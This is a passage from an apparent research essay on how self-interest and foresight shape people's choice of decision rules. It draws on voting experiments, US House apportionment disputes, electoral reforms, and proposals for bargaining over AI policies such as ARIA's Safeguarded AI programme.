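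Participants chose approval voting 60% of the time when they knew their position and 62% when they did not. These totals could hide a lot of self-interest, since some positions gain from approval voting and others lose. Between their two choices, 30% of participants switched rules. To test for self-interest directly, Bol and colleagues calculated how much better each position, together with its mirror image on the other side of the line, had done under approval voting in the practice elections. Among people who knew their position, each extra point made choosing approval voting about 2 percentage points more likely, a difference of 30 percentage points between the lowest and highest values. The estimate was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). *People's Favorite Electoral Rule Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, an earlier conference abstract by Bol, Blais and colleagues, reported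 without qualification that participants who know their position favor the rule that serves them best. The published estimate points the same way but is too uncertain to establish this.

The effect may have been hard to detect partly because participants had little foresight even when they knew their position. Someone at position 17 would want candidates on the right to win, but could only guess which rule would help them from eight elections in which the rules had produced similar results. By contrast, Weber's participants could work out from the diagram whether their group's support mattered.

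The experiment also tested whether people's values affected their choices. At the end, participants answered two survey questions about equality, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 to 8. Behind the veil, people were 4.3 percentage points more likely to choose approval voting for each step up the scale (p = 0.04), compared with 2.2 points when they knew their position (p = 0.06). The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), so the experiment does not show that ignorance made people act more on their values.

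Egalitarian participants favored approval voting only in sessions where it had spread the winnings more widely. Where both rules had been equally egalitarian, their values made no difference to which rule they chose. This suggests that they cared about how the rule spread the winnings and not about the act of approving several candidates. Their preference over rules was therefore induced by outcomes, although it was not selfish.

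### Thresholds chosen before and after people learn their stakes

Two experiments by overlapping teams come closest to testing how rule choices change when people can foresee the results. In both, five people decide whether to make a change or keep the status quo, which pays everyone nothing. The change would give each person a gain or a loss that the computer draws at random. Each participant proposes how many votes, from one to five, the change should need. The group then votes under one of the proposals.

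The best threshold depends on how much is at stake for each side. Suppose supporters gain E₊ on average and opponents lose E₋. If a of the n members support the change, it raises the expected total when a × E₊ is greater than (n − a) × E₋. The threshold that maximizes the expected total is therefore

k = n × E₋ / (E₋ + E₊), rounded up to a whole number.

If supporters gain €2 and opponents lose €5, the formula gives 25/7, or about 3.6, so the change should need four votes. The formula does not include the chance that a given person will gain, because people's votes show how many gain.

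Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, asked 130 people in Nuremberg to each propose thresholds for 21 sets of possible gains and losses, before they knew whether they would gain or lose. The computer then played out three of the sets, and participants left with between €3 and €27. When they chose, all five members of a group had the same prospects, so a selfish person and a generous one should have proposed the same threshold unless they disliked risk or inequality. The table shows their proposals.

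| Best threshold | Proposed 1 | Proposed 2 | Proposed 3 | Proposed 4 | Proposed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 25% | 17% | 8% | 11% |
| 2 | 24% | 27% | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% | 35% | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 11% | 22% | 24% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 48% |

People raised the threshold when opponents had more to lose, but not by enough. When the best threshold rose by one vote, the average proposal rose by 0.43 votes. Only 34% of proposals matched the best threshold. People showed no general attachment to simple majority rule, which made up 23% of proposals and was best in 24% of cases. If everyone then voted in their own interest, the proposals would have earned a group €1.97 on average, or 63% of the €3.11 from the best thresholds. Always using simple majority would have earned €1.82.

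The most damaging proposals made it easy for the wrong side to win. They were 16% of all proposals but caused 59% of the loss. For example, some participants let a single opponent block a change that would have brought large gains to a few people and small losses to the rest. Participants also proposed higher thresholds when a loss became more likely, although the likelihood should not have affected their choice.

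Participants in this experiment did not know who would gain, so they had no conflict of interest, but they still often disagreed. When five votes were best, for example, the percentages in the table imply that two participants picked at random would have proposed the same threshold only about three times in ten. In Vanberg and Buchanan's terms, the participants had the same interests but different theories. Sixty of the 130 followed the best threshold closely, while 24 tended to move slightly in the wrong direction.

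In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) let people propose the number of votes needed to pass a change, after each had privately learned their own gain or loss from it. They ran three versions of the experiment in Mannheim with 155 people, who played 15 rounds in changing groups and were paid for one. A selfish person should propose one vote if they stand to gain, because they can then pass the change alone, and five votes if they stand to lose, because they can then block it.

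In the version with 45 people, gains and losses ranged from 10 cents to €7 and were equally likely, so simple majority was best for the group. Among people with something at stake, 25.4% of proposals were not the selfish one. People departed from self-interest much more often when it cost them little. They did so in 33% of cases for gains and 39% for losses when the amount was 10 to 50 cents, compared with 19% for gains and 15% for losses when it was €1 to €7.

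In a version with 55 people, each person had a 20% chance of gaining €14 and an 80% chance of losing €1. The change raised the total payoff even if only one person gained, so one vote should have been enough to adopt it.

| Own result from the change | Proposed 1 | Proposed 2 | Proposed 3 | Proposed 4 | Proposed 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains €14 | 88% | 3% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Loses €1 | 19% | 11% | 9% | 6% | 56% |

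The losers could have been generous at little cost. If a loser proposed that one vote be enough to pass the change, the proposal took effect, and everyone then voted selfishly, the change would pass whenever at least one of the other four had drawn €14, which happens 59% of the time. Compared with blocking the change, this would cost the loser 59 cents on average and give the other four a total of about €9.64. More than half of the losers' proposals would have let the proposer block the change alone, and fewer than a fifth were fully efficient. About a quarter fell in between, where a moderately generous person could have ended up.

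These figures are only roughly comparable with the choices in Nuremberg for cases where one vote was also best, because the payoffs, the participants and the number of rounds all differed. In Nuremberg, people who did not know their own result proposed one vote 39% of the time and five votes 11% of the time. In Mannheim, the shares were 33% and 44% for winners and losers combined. So knowing their own stakes hardly reduced the share of people who proposed the best rule, but it made them about four times as likely to propose the most obstructive one. Hoffmann and Renes ran a more direct comparison, in which people chose among simple majority, a mechanism with payments between the members, a rule that always keeps the status quo and a random decision. Grüner and colleagues report that this experiment, like Weber's, found different choices before and after people learned their preferences.

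The effect on the group of letting people choose a threshold after they knew their stakes was uncertain. In the version with asymmetric stakes, the average payoff was €1.30 a round, well above the €0.44 that simple majority would have produced with selfish voting. Not all of this gain came from generosity. Even if everyone had been completely selfish, the average would have been €0.88, because the computer would have picked a winner's proposal about a fifth of the time and the winner would have pushed the change through.

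Engelmann and Grüner also had 55 people vote under a fixed simple majority rule with the same stakes. Groups that could choose a rule earned about €0.47 more per person in each round, but the difference was not significant (p > 0.5). People who stood to lose from the change were 11 percentage points more likely to vote for it under the fixed rule than in groups that chose their rule. The researchers suggest that people may feel entitled to vote selfishly after proposing a generous rule. A programming error complicates the results with chosen rules, because the computer always applied the proposal of the group member with the lowest identification number instead of picking one at random. The researchers tested whether this affected proposals and found one significant result in 40 tests, about what chance would produce.

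People were less selfish about rules than about outcomes. In the version with symmetric stakes, only 4.3% of the final votes went against the voter's own interest, compared with 25.4% of the proposals. Part of the gap may come from confusion, because it is easier to see which way to vote than which threshold helps. About 7% of proposals favored the side opposed to the proposer's interest, which looks like error. But too many proposals fell between the selfish threshold and the efficient one for confusion to be the full explanation. This is some evidence that a dispute over rules can be milder than the same dispute over outcomes, even when people know what they stand to gain.

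### Majority vote or a random decider

Harms, Landwehr and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural Preferences, Self-Interest, and Communication*, looked for procedural preferences in a setting where majority voting went against some participants' interests. They put 162 students in groups of three and divided 24 points unequally among the members of each group. The group had to decide whether to keep this division or give everyone eight points. Each member first chose between deciding by majority vote and letting one randomly selected member decide. The computer then drew one of the three choices and applied it.

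Suppose the members have 0, 6 and 18 points. Under majority vote, the two poorer members will choose equal shares, and everyone will get 8. Under the random procedure, the richest member has a one in three chance of deciding and keeping the 18 points. The richest member therefore expects 11.3 points from the random procedure and the poorest only 5.3, compared with 8 each from the majority vote, so the two have opposite induced preferences over the procedures.

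The experiment had three versions. In the first, 48 people knew only their own points and the total. In the second, 66 people knew everyone's points. In the third, 48 people knew everyone's points and could also exchange chat messages before choosing a procedure. The most informative participants are those who could expect more points from the random procedure. The table shows the estimated share of them who chose majority vote instead.

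| What participants had | Chose majority vote against their own interest |
|---|---|
| Own points and the total only | 35% |
| Everyone's points | 20% |
| Everyone's points and a chat | 62% |

With full information and no chat, self-interest predicted about four in five of these choices. It predicted less well when people did not know the others' points, which makes sense because working out the better procedure then takes difficult arithmetic and majority vote is an obvious default. Harms and colleagues treat the gap in error rates (35% against 20%) as insignificant because the confidence intervals overlap. But their regression shows that having an interest in the random procedure reduced support for majority voting significantly less when information was limited. Limited information probably weakened the effect of self-interest, but this sample cannot measure the size of that change well.

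Generosity alone doesn't explain why some students gave up expected points for a majority vote, because they generally voted as self-interest predicted when the group decided on the division. A rich member motivated by generosity would have voted for equal shares. Someone who chooses the majority vote, votes to keep the points and loses seems to care about the procedure itself. This is better evidence for a procedural preference than Weber's, because these participants gave up expected points.

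Chatting had the largest effect in the experiment. It raised support for a majority vote from about 12% to about 52% among people with the most to lose from one, an expected 3.3 points. The researchers think that talking activated ideas about fairness and democracy. The most common terms in the messages were "equal distribution" and "majority vote", so people were discussing the decision. But in a group with 0, 6 and 18 points, both poorer members gain from a majority vote, and the richest member hears two arguments for it and none against. Self-interested persuasion would produce the same pattern. Letting participants talk only to people in other groups, who have nothing at stake in their choice, could separate the two explanations.

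### Reaching agreement, and keeping to it later

Knowing one's position can also make it harder for a group to agree, because it can affect how one sees the arguments. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer had pairs of students negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. Everyone read the same case materials, but some pairs learned which side they would represent before reading and others only afterward. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Their predictions of what a judge would award also differed more, by about $18,600 compared with $6,900, although they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

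All the pairs knew their roles by the time they negotiated, so their interests were the same in both conditions. The students who already had a side when they read the evidence seem to have interpreted it in that side's favor. They were settling a claim rather than choosing a rule, but disputes over rules also depend on arguments about fairness. The result suggests that a town that first learns it would gain 12 under the utilitarian rule may then find the case for that rule more convincing. In that case, foresight would create sincere disagreements about fairness as well as strategic ones, and the order in which the parties see arguments and payoffs would matter.

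In experiments from 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the veil of ignorance to artificial intelligence. Across five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help some members of a group. The assistant could either raise the group's total or give priority to the worst-off member, a choice much like that between the utilitarian and maximin rules. Participants who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did, and they justified their choices in terms of fairness more often. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference in choices.

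The participants later learned how the assistant would affect them and could change their choice. Those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original choice, even when they would have gained from switching. So a commitment made in ignorance may partly survive foresight, at least briefly. But the assistant operated in a simple game with two principles, and the choice lasted only a few rounds. People living under a real AI policy would have longer to regret a choice and much more reason to try to reverse it.

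### How much self-interest explains

When people could work out which rule paid them most and did not discuss it, self-interest usually predicted at least half of their choices and sometimes nearly all of them. It predicted 56% of the choices of people who stood to lose €1 in Mannheim, about 75% in the version with symmetric stakes, and about 80% among those whose self-interest favored the random procedure in the experiment with three-person groups. People who stood to gain €14 chose the selfish rule 88% of the time, but that rule was also the best one for the group.

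The 88% figure gives a measure of noise. Those winners had no selfish or generous reason to propose anything other than one vote, so the remaining 12% must reflect mistakes or a liking for larger majorities. If losers in the same experiment departed from self-interest equally often for those reasons, that would explain 12 of the 44 percentage points by which they fell short of complete selfishness. Generosity would explain up to 32 points, or roughly a third of their choices. This estimate is rough because losers might make more or fewer mistakes than winners.

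People also departed less from self-interest when they had more to lose by it, both in Mannheim, when the stakes went from cents to euros, and in the three-person groups, when more points were at stake. The experiments therefore give better evidence that such preferences exist than of how they would affect a dispute over something valuable.

The stakes in Weber's experiment were even smaller than they appear, because the computer applied only one choice out of more than a thousand in a typical session. In the five-group case, a member of one of the smallest groups who chose the comparison system over the proportional one could raise their chance of winning €12.50 by 12.5 percentage points. That is worth €1.56 if the choice takes effect, but only about 0.15 cents after allowing for the chance that it will not. Experimenters defend this method by arguing that each choice matters only if the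 computer selects it, so people should treat each one as if it will be selected. People who reason this way will take the €1.56 seriously. Others may see a long series of choices with almost no consequences, and so have little reason not to act on a principle or choose without thinking.

Students make up most of the samples, and about 60% of Weber's were studying economics or business. Weber argues that the difference between choices made behind the veil and in front of it might be larger or smaller in the general population, but would be very unlikely to reverse. That is reasonable, but the size of the difference is less certain, because the share of people willing to pay for fairness could easily differ between economics students and, say, elected officials. The samples were also small. Bol and colleagues calculated that they would have needed between 340 and 374 people in each condition,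 instead of 252, to detect the influence of egalitarian values reliably at a strict level of significance.

Laboratory positions also differ from real ones because the computer assigned them only minutes before the choice and participants lost them within the hour. Participants chose in private, for themselves and for a single decision, whereas delegates answer to people who may object to giving up their water or money on principle. This could make real choices more selfish. However, real parties often meet again, which gives them more reason than a group of strangers to keep commitments. These experiments therefore leave Grofman and Uhlaner's claim that such commitments help keep rules in place largely untested, since no group had to live under the rule it chose for more than a few rounds.

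## Historical choices of rules whose results could be calculated

Experimenters can control what people know when they choose a rule, but they usually offer only a few euros. Legislators and parties have chosen rules with real power at stake, and sometimes they could calculate the results beforehand. The clearest record comes from the US House of Representatives. The Constitution requires Congress to divide House seats among the states in proportion to population, but it does not specify how to handle fractions. A state's quota, its exact proportional share of the seats, is almost never a whole number, so Congress needs a rounding method, and different methods sometimes give a seat to different states.

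### One seat in 1941

By 1941 Congress was choosing between two methods. Both divide every state's population by a common divisor and round the results, adjusting the divisor until the seats add up to the size of the House. The method of major fractions, which Senator Daniel Webster proposed in the 1830s, rounds up above the halfway point, so a state needs a result of 6.5 to get a seventh seat. Joseph Hill, a statistician at the Census Bureau, proposed the other method in 1911, and the Harvard mathematician Edward Huntington developed it as the method of equal proportions. It rounds up above the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers (the square root of their product), which is √(6 × 7), or about 6.481, for a seventh seat and √(17 × 18), or about 17.493, for an 18th. This rounding point is further below halfway for small numbers, so small states can get an extra seat slightly more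 easily under equal proportions.

Dividing a state's population by its rounding point gives the largest divisor at which it would receive the extra seat. Of two states competing for the last seat, the one with the larger figure gets it. The 1940 populations published by the U.S. Census Bureau, about 1,949,400 for Arkansas and 5,256,100 for Michigan, give these figures:

| Method | Arkansas, for a 7th seat | Michigan, for an 18th seat | Who gets the seat |
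|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 300,797 | 300,472 | Arkansas |
| Major fractions | 299,906 | 300,349 | Michigan |

All the other states had the same number of seats under both methods. With about 5,700 more residents, Michigan would have had 18 seats under either.

The principle behind equal proportions is to minimize the percentage difference between states' average district sizes, and the principle behind major fractions is to minimize the absolute difference in representatives per person. A third principle, which James Dean of Dartmouth proposed to Webster in 1832, is to minimize the absolute difference in average district size. The next table applies all three principles to the disputed seat.

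| Difference between the two states | Arkansas 7, Michigan 17 | Arkansas 6, Michigan 18 |
|---|---|---|
| District size, in percent | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| Representatives per million people | 0.357 | 0.347 |
| People per district | 30,699 | 32,892 |

The seat should go to Arkansas under the first and third measures and to Michigan under the second. The Congressional Research Service calls the choice between the two methods a policy matter that depends on which differences Congress most wants to minimize.

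Congress had arranged to see the results before it chose a method. A 1929 law required the president to report each state's seats under both methods, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 2*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Population. 16th decennial census of population* (1941) set out the two lists on January 8. On February 18 the House passed a bill for equal proportions by 210 votes to 142, according to Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 11*.

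The economist H. Peyton Young writes in *Fairness in Apportionment* (2004) that all House Democrats except those from Michigan supported the change and all Republicans opposed it. Arkansas was solidly Democratic, while Michigan leaned Republican. Such a split would have been almost impossible if members' opinions about rounding had been unrelated to party.

The Democrats could expect to gain less than a whole seat. Franklin Roosevelt had won 78% of the vote in Arkansas in 1940 and had lost Michigan by only about 7,000 votes out of two million, so a Democrat might well have won an extra Michigan district. The party also had a comfortable majority. In the laboratory, people departed from self-interest more often when little was at stake, but the House divided almost perfectly along party lines even though the stakes were small. One likely reason is that most members had no strong opinion about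 geometric means and lost nothing by voting with their party.

The bill also covered every later census. This made it harder for members to see where their interests lay, as Buchanan's argument implies, but it didn't bring them together. As in the earlier calculation about partial foresight, the less two rules differ on average, the less foresight it takes to divide the parties. Neither party could expect to gain much in the long run from either rounding method, so a single predictable seat was enough to divide them.

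One more seat would have ended the dispute between Arkansas and Michigan, but the bill fixed the House at 435. By the Census Bureau's figures, the 436th seat would have gone to Michigan under equal proportions and to Arkansas under major fractions, so both methods would have given Arkansas seven seats and Michigan 18. Ten years earlier the two methods had agreed on every seat, so nobody could have gained by switching.

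*Deschler's Precedents* instead says Congress acted on reports from the House Census Committee that incorporated the recommendations of prominent scientists. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences, whose members included John von Neumann, had supported equal proportions, arguing that it stood in the middle of five methods ranked by how much they favored small states. Young objects that being in the middle of a list does not make a method neutral. Over the 22 censuses from 1790 to 2000, equal proportions would have given the smaller states about 3.6% more seats than their quotas, while major fractions would have given them almost exactly their quotas. Young (2001), in *Dividing the House*, concludes that politics played a role in the switch but that the scientific arguments bolstered the Democrats' case.

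### How earlier methods served their sponsors

After the first census, Alexander Hamilton proposed giving each state the whole number in its quota, or proportional share of seats, and then giving the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions. Thomas Jefferson wanted to divide each state's population by a common divisor and drop every fraction. In a House of 120, Virginia's quota was just under 21 seats, and it would have received 21 under Hamilton's method and 22 under Jefferson's. Jefferson and President George Washington were both Virginians. Washington vetoed the bill based on Hamilton's method, the first presidential veto, and Congress then passed one based on Jefferson's. Washington gave constitutional reasons, including that some states would have had more than one representative for every 30,000 people.

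Dropping fractions hurts small states much more than large ones. Over the first five apportionments, New York's quotas added up to 123.6 and it received 128 seats, while Delaware's added up to 8.5 and it received six. By the 1830s New England was losing ground, and John Quincy Adams of Massachusetts suggested rounding every fraction up, which would have saved his region a couple of seats. Webster, who also represented Massachusetts, thought a less obviously self-serving proposal would be wiser and suggested rounding to the nearest whole number. Congress rejected the idea but adopted it after the 1840 census. Webster's restraint suggests that foresight can moderate a proposal, because it is hard to win support for a rule that looks tailored to its sponsor when opponents can also calculate the results.

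In 1850 Congress returned to Hamilton's method under another name. In 1881 the chief clerk of the Census Office found that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. In 1901 a committee gave Congress a table for every House size from 350 to 400, in which Maine had four seats at some sizes and three at others. A representative from Maine complained, and the committee's chairman replied that, according to rumor, the representative's own seat was in danger. Congress chose a House of 386, at which no state lost a seat. Adding seats avoided a conflict over rounding, but Congress gave up that option when it fixed the size of the House.

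### Parties choosing an electoral system

The results of apportionment rules are unusually easy to predict because people don't move between states to influence the rounding. The effects of electoral systems are harder to predict because parties and voters respond to the rules, but parties still try. Carles Boix argues in *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999) that ruling parties choose the system that will give them the most seats, and that this explains why some countries adopted proportional representation in the early 20th century and others did not.

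The model places voters evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. At first only those between 0.5 and 1 can vote, and a Liberal party at 0.65 and a Conservative party at 0.85 each win half of them. Everyone then gets the vote, and a Socialist party enters at just above 0.35. If people vote for the nearest party, the Socialists now get slightly more than half of the votes and the two old parties get about a quarter each. If every district had the same mix of voters, plurality voting would leave the old parties with no seats, whereas proportional representation would give them about half of the seats in total. Voters on the right could avoid this by uniting behind one party, but they can't tell which one because the two are tied, so the old parties replace plurality voting with proportional representation.

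If the Liberals stand at 0.75 instead, they are clearly the larger of the old parties. They can expect Conservative voters to join them to keep the Socialists out, and can then move toward the center, so they keep plurality. They also keep it if the Socialists are weak. Boix matches the first situation to Denmark and Sweden, which adopted proportional representation, and the second to Britain, where the Conservatives had become the dominant party on the right. Weak socialist parties explain why the United States kept its system. Boix reports that a statistical test on advanced democracies supports the theory.

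Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007) reject the view that a divided right adopted proportional representation to protect itself from the left. They point out that proportional systems tend to strengthen the left and increase redistribution, so adopting one would have been a strange defense. In their account, the right accepted proportional representation where employers and workers already cooperated closely, because it valued a say in how they regulated training and labor markets. Both explanations are about induced preferences and assume foresight, but Cusack and colleagues assume that parties considered the policies that would follow as well as their seats. Other scholars think that a radical left forced the change or that most parties agreed to it.

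Poland changed its electoral law before every election for a decade, which allows a closer look at what parties expected. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, studied five of these changes between 1989 and 2001, using opinion polls, roll-call votes, committee transcripts and interviews with the people who designed the laws. Each party's support for a law closely followed how it expected the law to affect its share of seats, and this link became more consistent over time.

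Those expectations were often wrong, at least at first. *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?* (2002), which covers 1989 to 1993, also describes the Polish parties as trying to maximize their seats but finds that their efforts were "hardly rewarded". In 1989 the communist authorities accepted a majoritarian system for the Senate, and the opposition movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats. In 1993 a new law excluded parties with less than 5% of the vote and coalitions with less than 8%. Several parties that had grown out of Solidarity fell below these thresholds. The former communists' alliance and the Peasant Party together won 66% of the seats with 36% of the votes.

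Polish parties can now calculate the effects of rule changes more easily. Haman (2024), in *The Electoral System and Election Results*, recalculated Poland's 2023 parliamentary election under nine changes to the system, such as a different formula for proportionality or a different number of districts. Such calculations work best for small changes. A larger reform may lead parties to merge or voters to switch parties, as Haman also discusses, which makes the previous election's votes a poor guide. The effect of the 1993 law, for example, depended on whether small parties would join forces.

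The Polish evidence fits Vanberg and Buchanan's distinction between interests and theories. The parties' interests were clear, but their theories about how the rules would work were poor. With better forecasts, some parties would have supported a different law and would have been just as partisan.

### Three referendums

Boix assumes that the ruling parties alone control the electoral rules, but a referendum can take that control from them. The Free Democrats dominated the Swiss parliament when voters approved proportional representation in 1918, and at the next election they fell from 103 of the 189 seats in the lower house to 60. A party that could foresee this loss would not have chosen the new system, but the referendum gave the choice to voters.

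The referendum results don't directly show why people voted as they did, but they can sometimes limit the possible explanations. New Zealanders voted on their electoral system on the same day as the 1993 general election. National and Labour together won about 70% of the vote and 95 of the 99 seats, so both would have had fewer seats under a proportional system. Nearly 54% of voters still chose such a system. If roughly the same people cast both ballots, at least a third of National and Labour voters must have supported the change, even if everyone who backed a smaller party did too.

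Those voters may have had selfish reasons even though they did not follow their party's interest in seats. Labour had won more votes than National in 1978 and 1981 but lost both elections, so its supporters could reasonably have thought the old system had kept the party out of government. Others may have wanted to punish both parties or make room for a new one.

In the British referendum of 2011, the Conservatives campaigned to keep first-past-the-post and the Liberal Democrats campaigned for the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Labour was divided. The Conservatives and Labour had together won 65% of the vote in the 2010 general election, close to the 67.9% who voted to keep the existing system. Purely partisan voting could have produced this result, but many other patterns could have too, so the totals don't show how much of the vote was partisan.

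Researchers can survey individual voters about their reasons. Bol and colleagues cite several studies that check whether people's values still predict their support for a system after allowing for what they could expect to gain from it. These studies find that values matter to both politicians and citizens. Because all of them are observational, they cannot rule out that people adopted the values that suited them.

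### Simulations published before the choice

Official bodies outside parliaments now also forecast who would gain from each rule. In December 2018 the body that runs the US transplant network replaced a rule that offered most donated livers first to patients in the same local area or region. The new rule uses distance from the donor's hospital. Officials had published computer simulations of competing rules during the consultation. Patients in New York, California and Massachusetts, where people typically had to be sicker before they received a liver, had sued to end the old rule. After the decision, hospitals mostly in the South and Midwest sued to stop the new one because they expected to lose livers to other areas.

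Each side favored the rule that was predicted to benefit it, and both argued in terms of patients' welfare. Supporters of the new rule said that a patient's chance of a transplant should not depend on where they live. Opponents said that moving organs farther would waste some of them and hurt poorer rural patients. Both concerns were real, and knowing the results in advance helped each side choose which one to stress.

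The European Union avoided a similar conflict over seats in its parliament. In 2011 a group of mathematicians proposed a fixed formula that gave each country five seats plus a share based on population. Governments could see that it would take seats from many medium-sized countries, and they did not adopt it. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, the remaining countries redistributed 27 of the UK's 73 seats and kept the others in reserve, so no country lost any. This resembles Congress's solution in 1901, and it worked only because there were spare seats.

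The US House has regularly had forecasts of apportionment results since 1941. The Congressional Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* analyzes how proposals to change the formula would affect each state. Congress has still kept the 1941 formula.

### Self-interest and sincere belief

According to the American Mathematical Society's *Apportionment*, people in the early disputes typically supported the method that best served their own interests, though they could also defend it with reasonable arguments. A Virginian might have argued for Jefferson's method because he calculated that it would give Virginia more seats, or because he sincerely believed that the Constitution ignores fractions. More examples of this kind would not distinguish the two motives, because both lead to the same choice.

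We can only tell whether legislators chose a rule for its result or because they trusted experts when the two explanations imply different votes. They did for Michigan's Democrats in the 1941 votes. If Democrats had simply trusted the National Academy's scientists, Michigan's Democrats should have voted with the rest of their party, but they voted for their state instead. This is good evidence about the Michigan delegation but weaker evidence about other Democrats, since nobody knows how they would have voted if the scientists had favored the method that gave the seat to Michigan.

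A change of position is also informative if the arguments have stayed the same. Boix notes that a party is usually content with an electoral system while it has an even chance of winning, and becomes more likely to press for reform the longer it is out of power. He uses this to explain why support for proportional representation grew in the British Labour Party by the late 1980s, after several defeats. The case for proportionality had not improved since Labour was last in government, but defeat may have led some members to take it seriously for the first time. Their belief would then be sincere even though self-interest had prompted it. The experiment with the injured motorcyclist also suggests that having a side can shape what people sincerely believe.

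Some people who argued about apportionment had no seat to gain. Huntington and the statistician Walter Willcox debated the two methods in the journal *Science* for more than 15 years, and neither could have known that the choice would one day decide a seat between Arkansas and Michigan. Huntington did have a reputation to protect, because he came to regard the method he defended as his own invention. Their debate shows that the arguments predated the dispute over that seat. Having a respectable argument already available may have made it easier for the Democrats to vote for their interests with a clear conscience.

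Young thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss such arguments as hypocrisy, because politicians would not rely on them if they did not persuade people. If so, principles can influence the choice of rule even when everyone involved is selfish. They limit which rules a party can decently propose, as Webster saw. But in 1941 both methods met that standard, so principles could not settle the choice between them.

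### Why the losers live with the rule

States can now determine very precisely whether an apportionment rule puts them at a disadvantage. After the 2020 census, New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents. Li (2022), in *The Malapportionment of the US House of Representatives*, calculates that New York would also have kept the seat under Webster's method, and finds that the method of equal proportions has produced biased results in eight of the nine apportionments since Congress adopted it. Yet neither New York nor any other state has managed to change the rule.

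Part of the explanation is that nobody has to vote for the formula any more. Congress failed to agree on any apportionment after the 1920 census, partly because of a dispute over methods. Since 1941, the formula has converted census figures into seat counts that take effect unless Congress acts, an arrangement that *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment* (2018) compares to a "machine that would go of itself". Anyone who wants a change must build a majority in both chambers, in addition to overcoming the obstacles to institutional change already discussed.

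A congressional majority for replacing the method of equal proportions is hard to find because most states have nothing to gain. When two methods differ by a single seat, only two delegations have a direct stake, and the other 48 will care only if the seat also matters to their party, as it did in 1941. The losing state also changes from one census to the next, so the losers never form a lasting group. Large states share a long-run interest in replacing equal proportions, but small states have as many Senate votes as large ones.

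Montana went to court after the 1990 census left it with one district of 803,655 people, while Washington had nine that averaged 543,105. Moving a seat from Washington to Montana would have reduced the gap from about 260,600 people to about 209,200, but increased it in percentage terms from 48% to 52%. Montana could therefore calculate that it would gain a second seat under Dean's principle but not under the one Congress had chosen. In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Department of Commerce v. Montana*, that Congress had acted within its constitutional limits. Montana had a reasonable principle on its side, but the Court left the choice between principles to Congress.

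Electoral systems change more often than rounding methods. In the two decades before 2013, over a third of the world's democracies changed the formula for electing their national legislatures, according to Riera (2013). This makes sense if losers weigh the difficulty of a reform against what they could gain from it. A new electoral system can shift dozens of seats and give a party control of the government, while a new rounding method usually moves one or two seats. Boix's theory also helps explain which electoral systems last. The parties that win under a system control the legislature that would have to replace it, and parties that expect to take turns in power may prefer to wait.

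In 2001, Young proposed that Congress return to Webster's method, which at the time happened to give every state the same number of seats as the existing formula. Congress could have switched without taking a seat from any state, but no state stood to gain one either, so none had an immediate reason to push for the change, and Congress kept the existing formula.

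## How frontiers of AI policies are computed and what they show each party

After a census, anyone can work out which states would gain from each rounding method. Working out how each party would fare under every policy an AI system might follow takes far more computation, but existing methods can do this for problems of modest size.

### The bargaining solver and the programme that followed

Dalrymple's 2022 design would have moved much of the negotiation into software. AI services called elicitors would help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model, and a learning algorithm would search for policies that do well under many weightings of those wants. A bargaining solver would then use the stakeholders' calculated utilities to select an efficient bargaining solution. If the solution was a lottery, the random numbers would come from a source that anyone could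 verify. Stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it. They would then decide whether to deploy the policy by weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority preferred.

The design does not specify the bargaining solution, the weights or what happens if the vote fails. What happens after a failed vote could matter as much as the rule. If the status quo remained, parties would accept any policy that improved on it. If the solver instead tried another rule, a majority might reject every proposal in turn, as could happen in the three-party case where each rule loses a pairwise vote to another. The option of a different voting procedure would not help a minority at this stage, because a majority that had seen the proposal and liked it would have no reason to adopt a stricter test. The minority would need to secure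 that test before the majority saw the proposal.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should also decide democratically how much weight each stakeholder group gets, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. But if the council met after the solver had run, its members could likewise see which weights would pass or defeat the proposal.

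Dalrymple went on to direct a research programme called Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government funds. In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million for work on its social side. ARIA's questions for applicants included which bargaining solutions could best deal with irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance for risk, and how to explore the Pareto frontier and find the policy that implements a bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps.

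The programme changed course a year later. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA therefore dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the programme and put the effort into a broader mathematical toolkit, with a formally verified firewall as a likely first demonstration. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that a timely international agreement to deploy AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The thesis still lists bargaining solutions among its open problems, including cases with partial or uncertain information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk. The parties in those cases could only partly foresee the results, which might make it easier for them to agree on a rule.

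### Tracing the frontier

The calculation usually starts from a Markov decision process, which lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A policy specifies which action to take. When there are several parties, the modeller defines a separate reward for each. Each policy then gives every party an expected total reward, and these totals form one row of a table like the one for the three towns and their reservoir.

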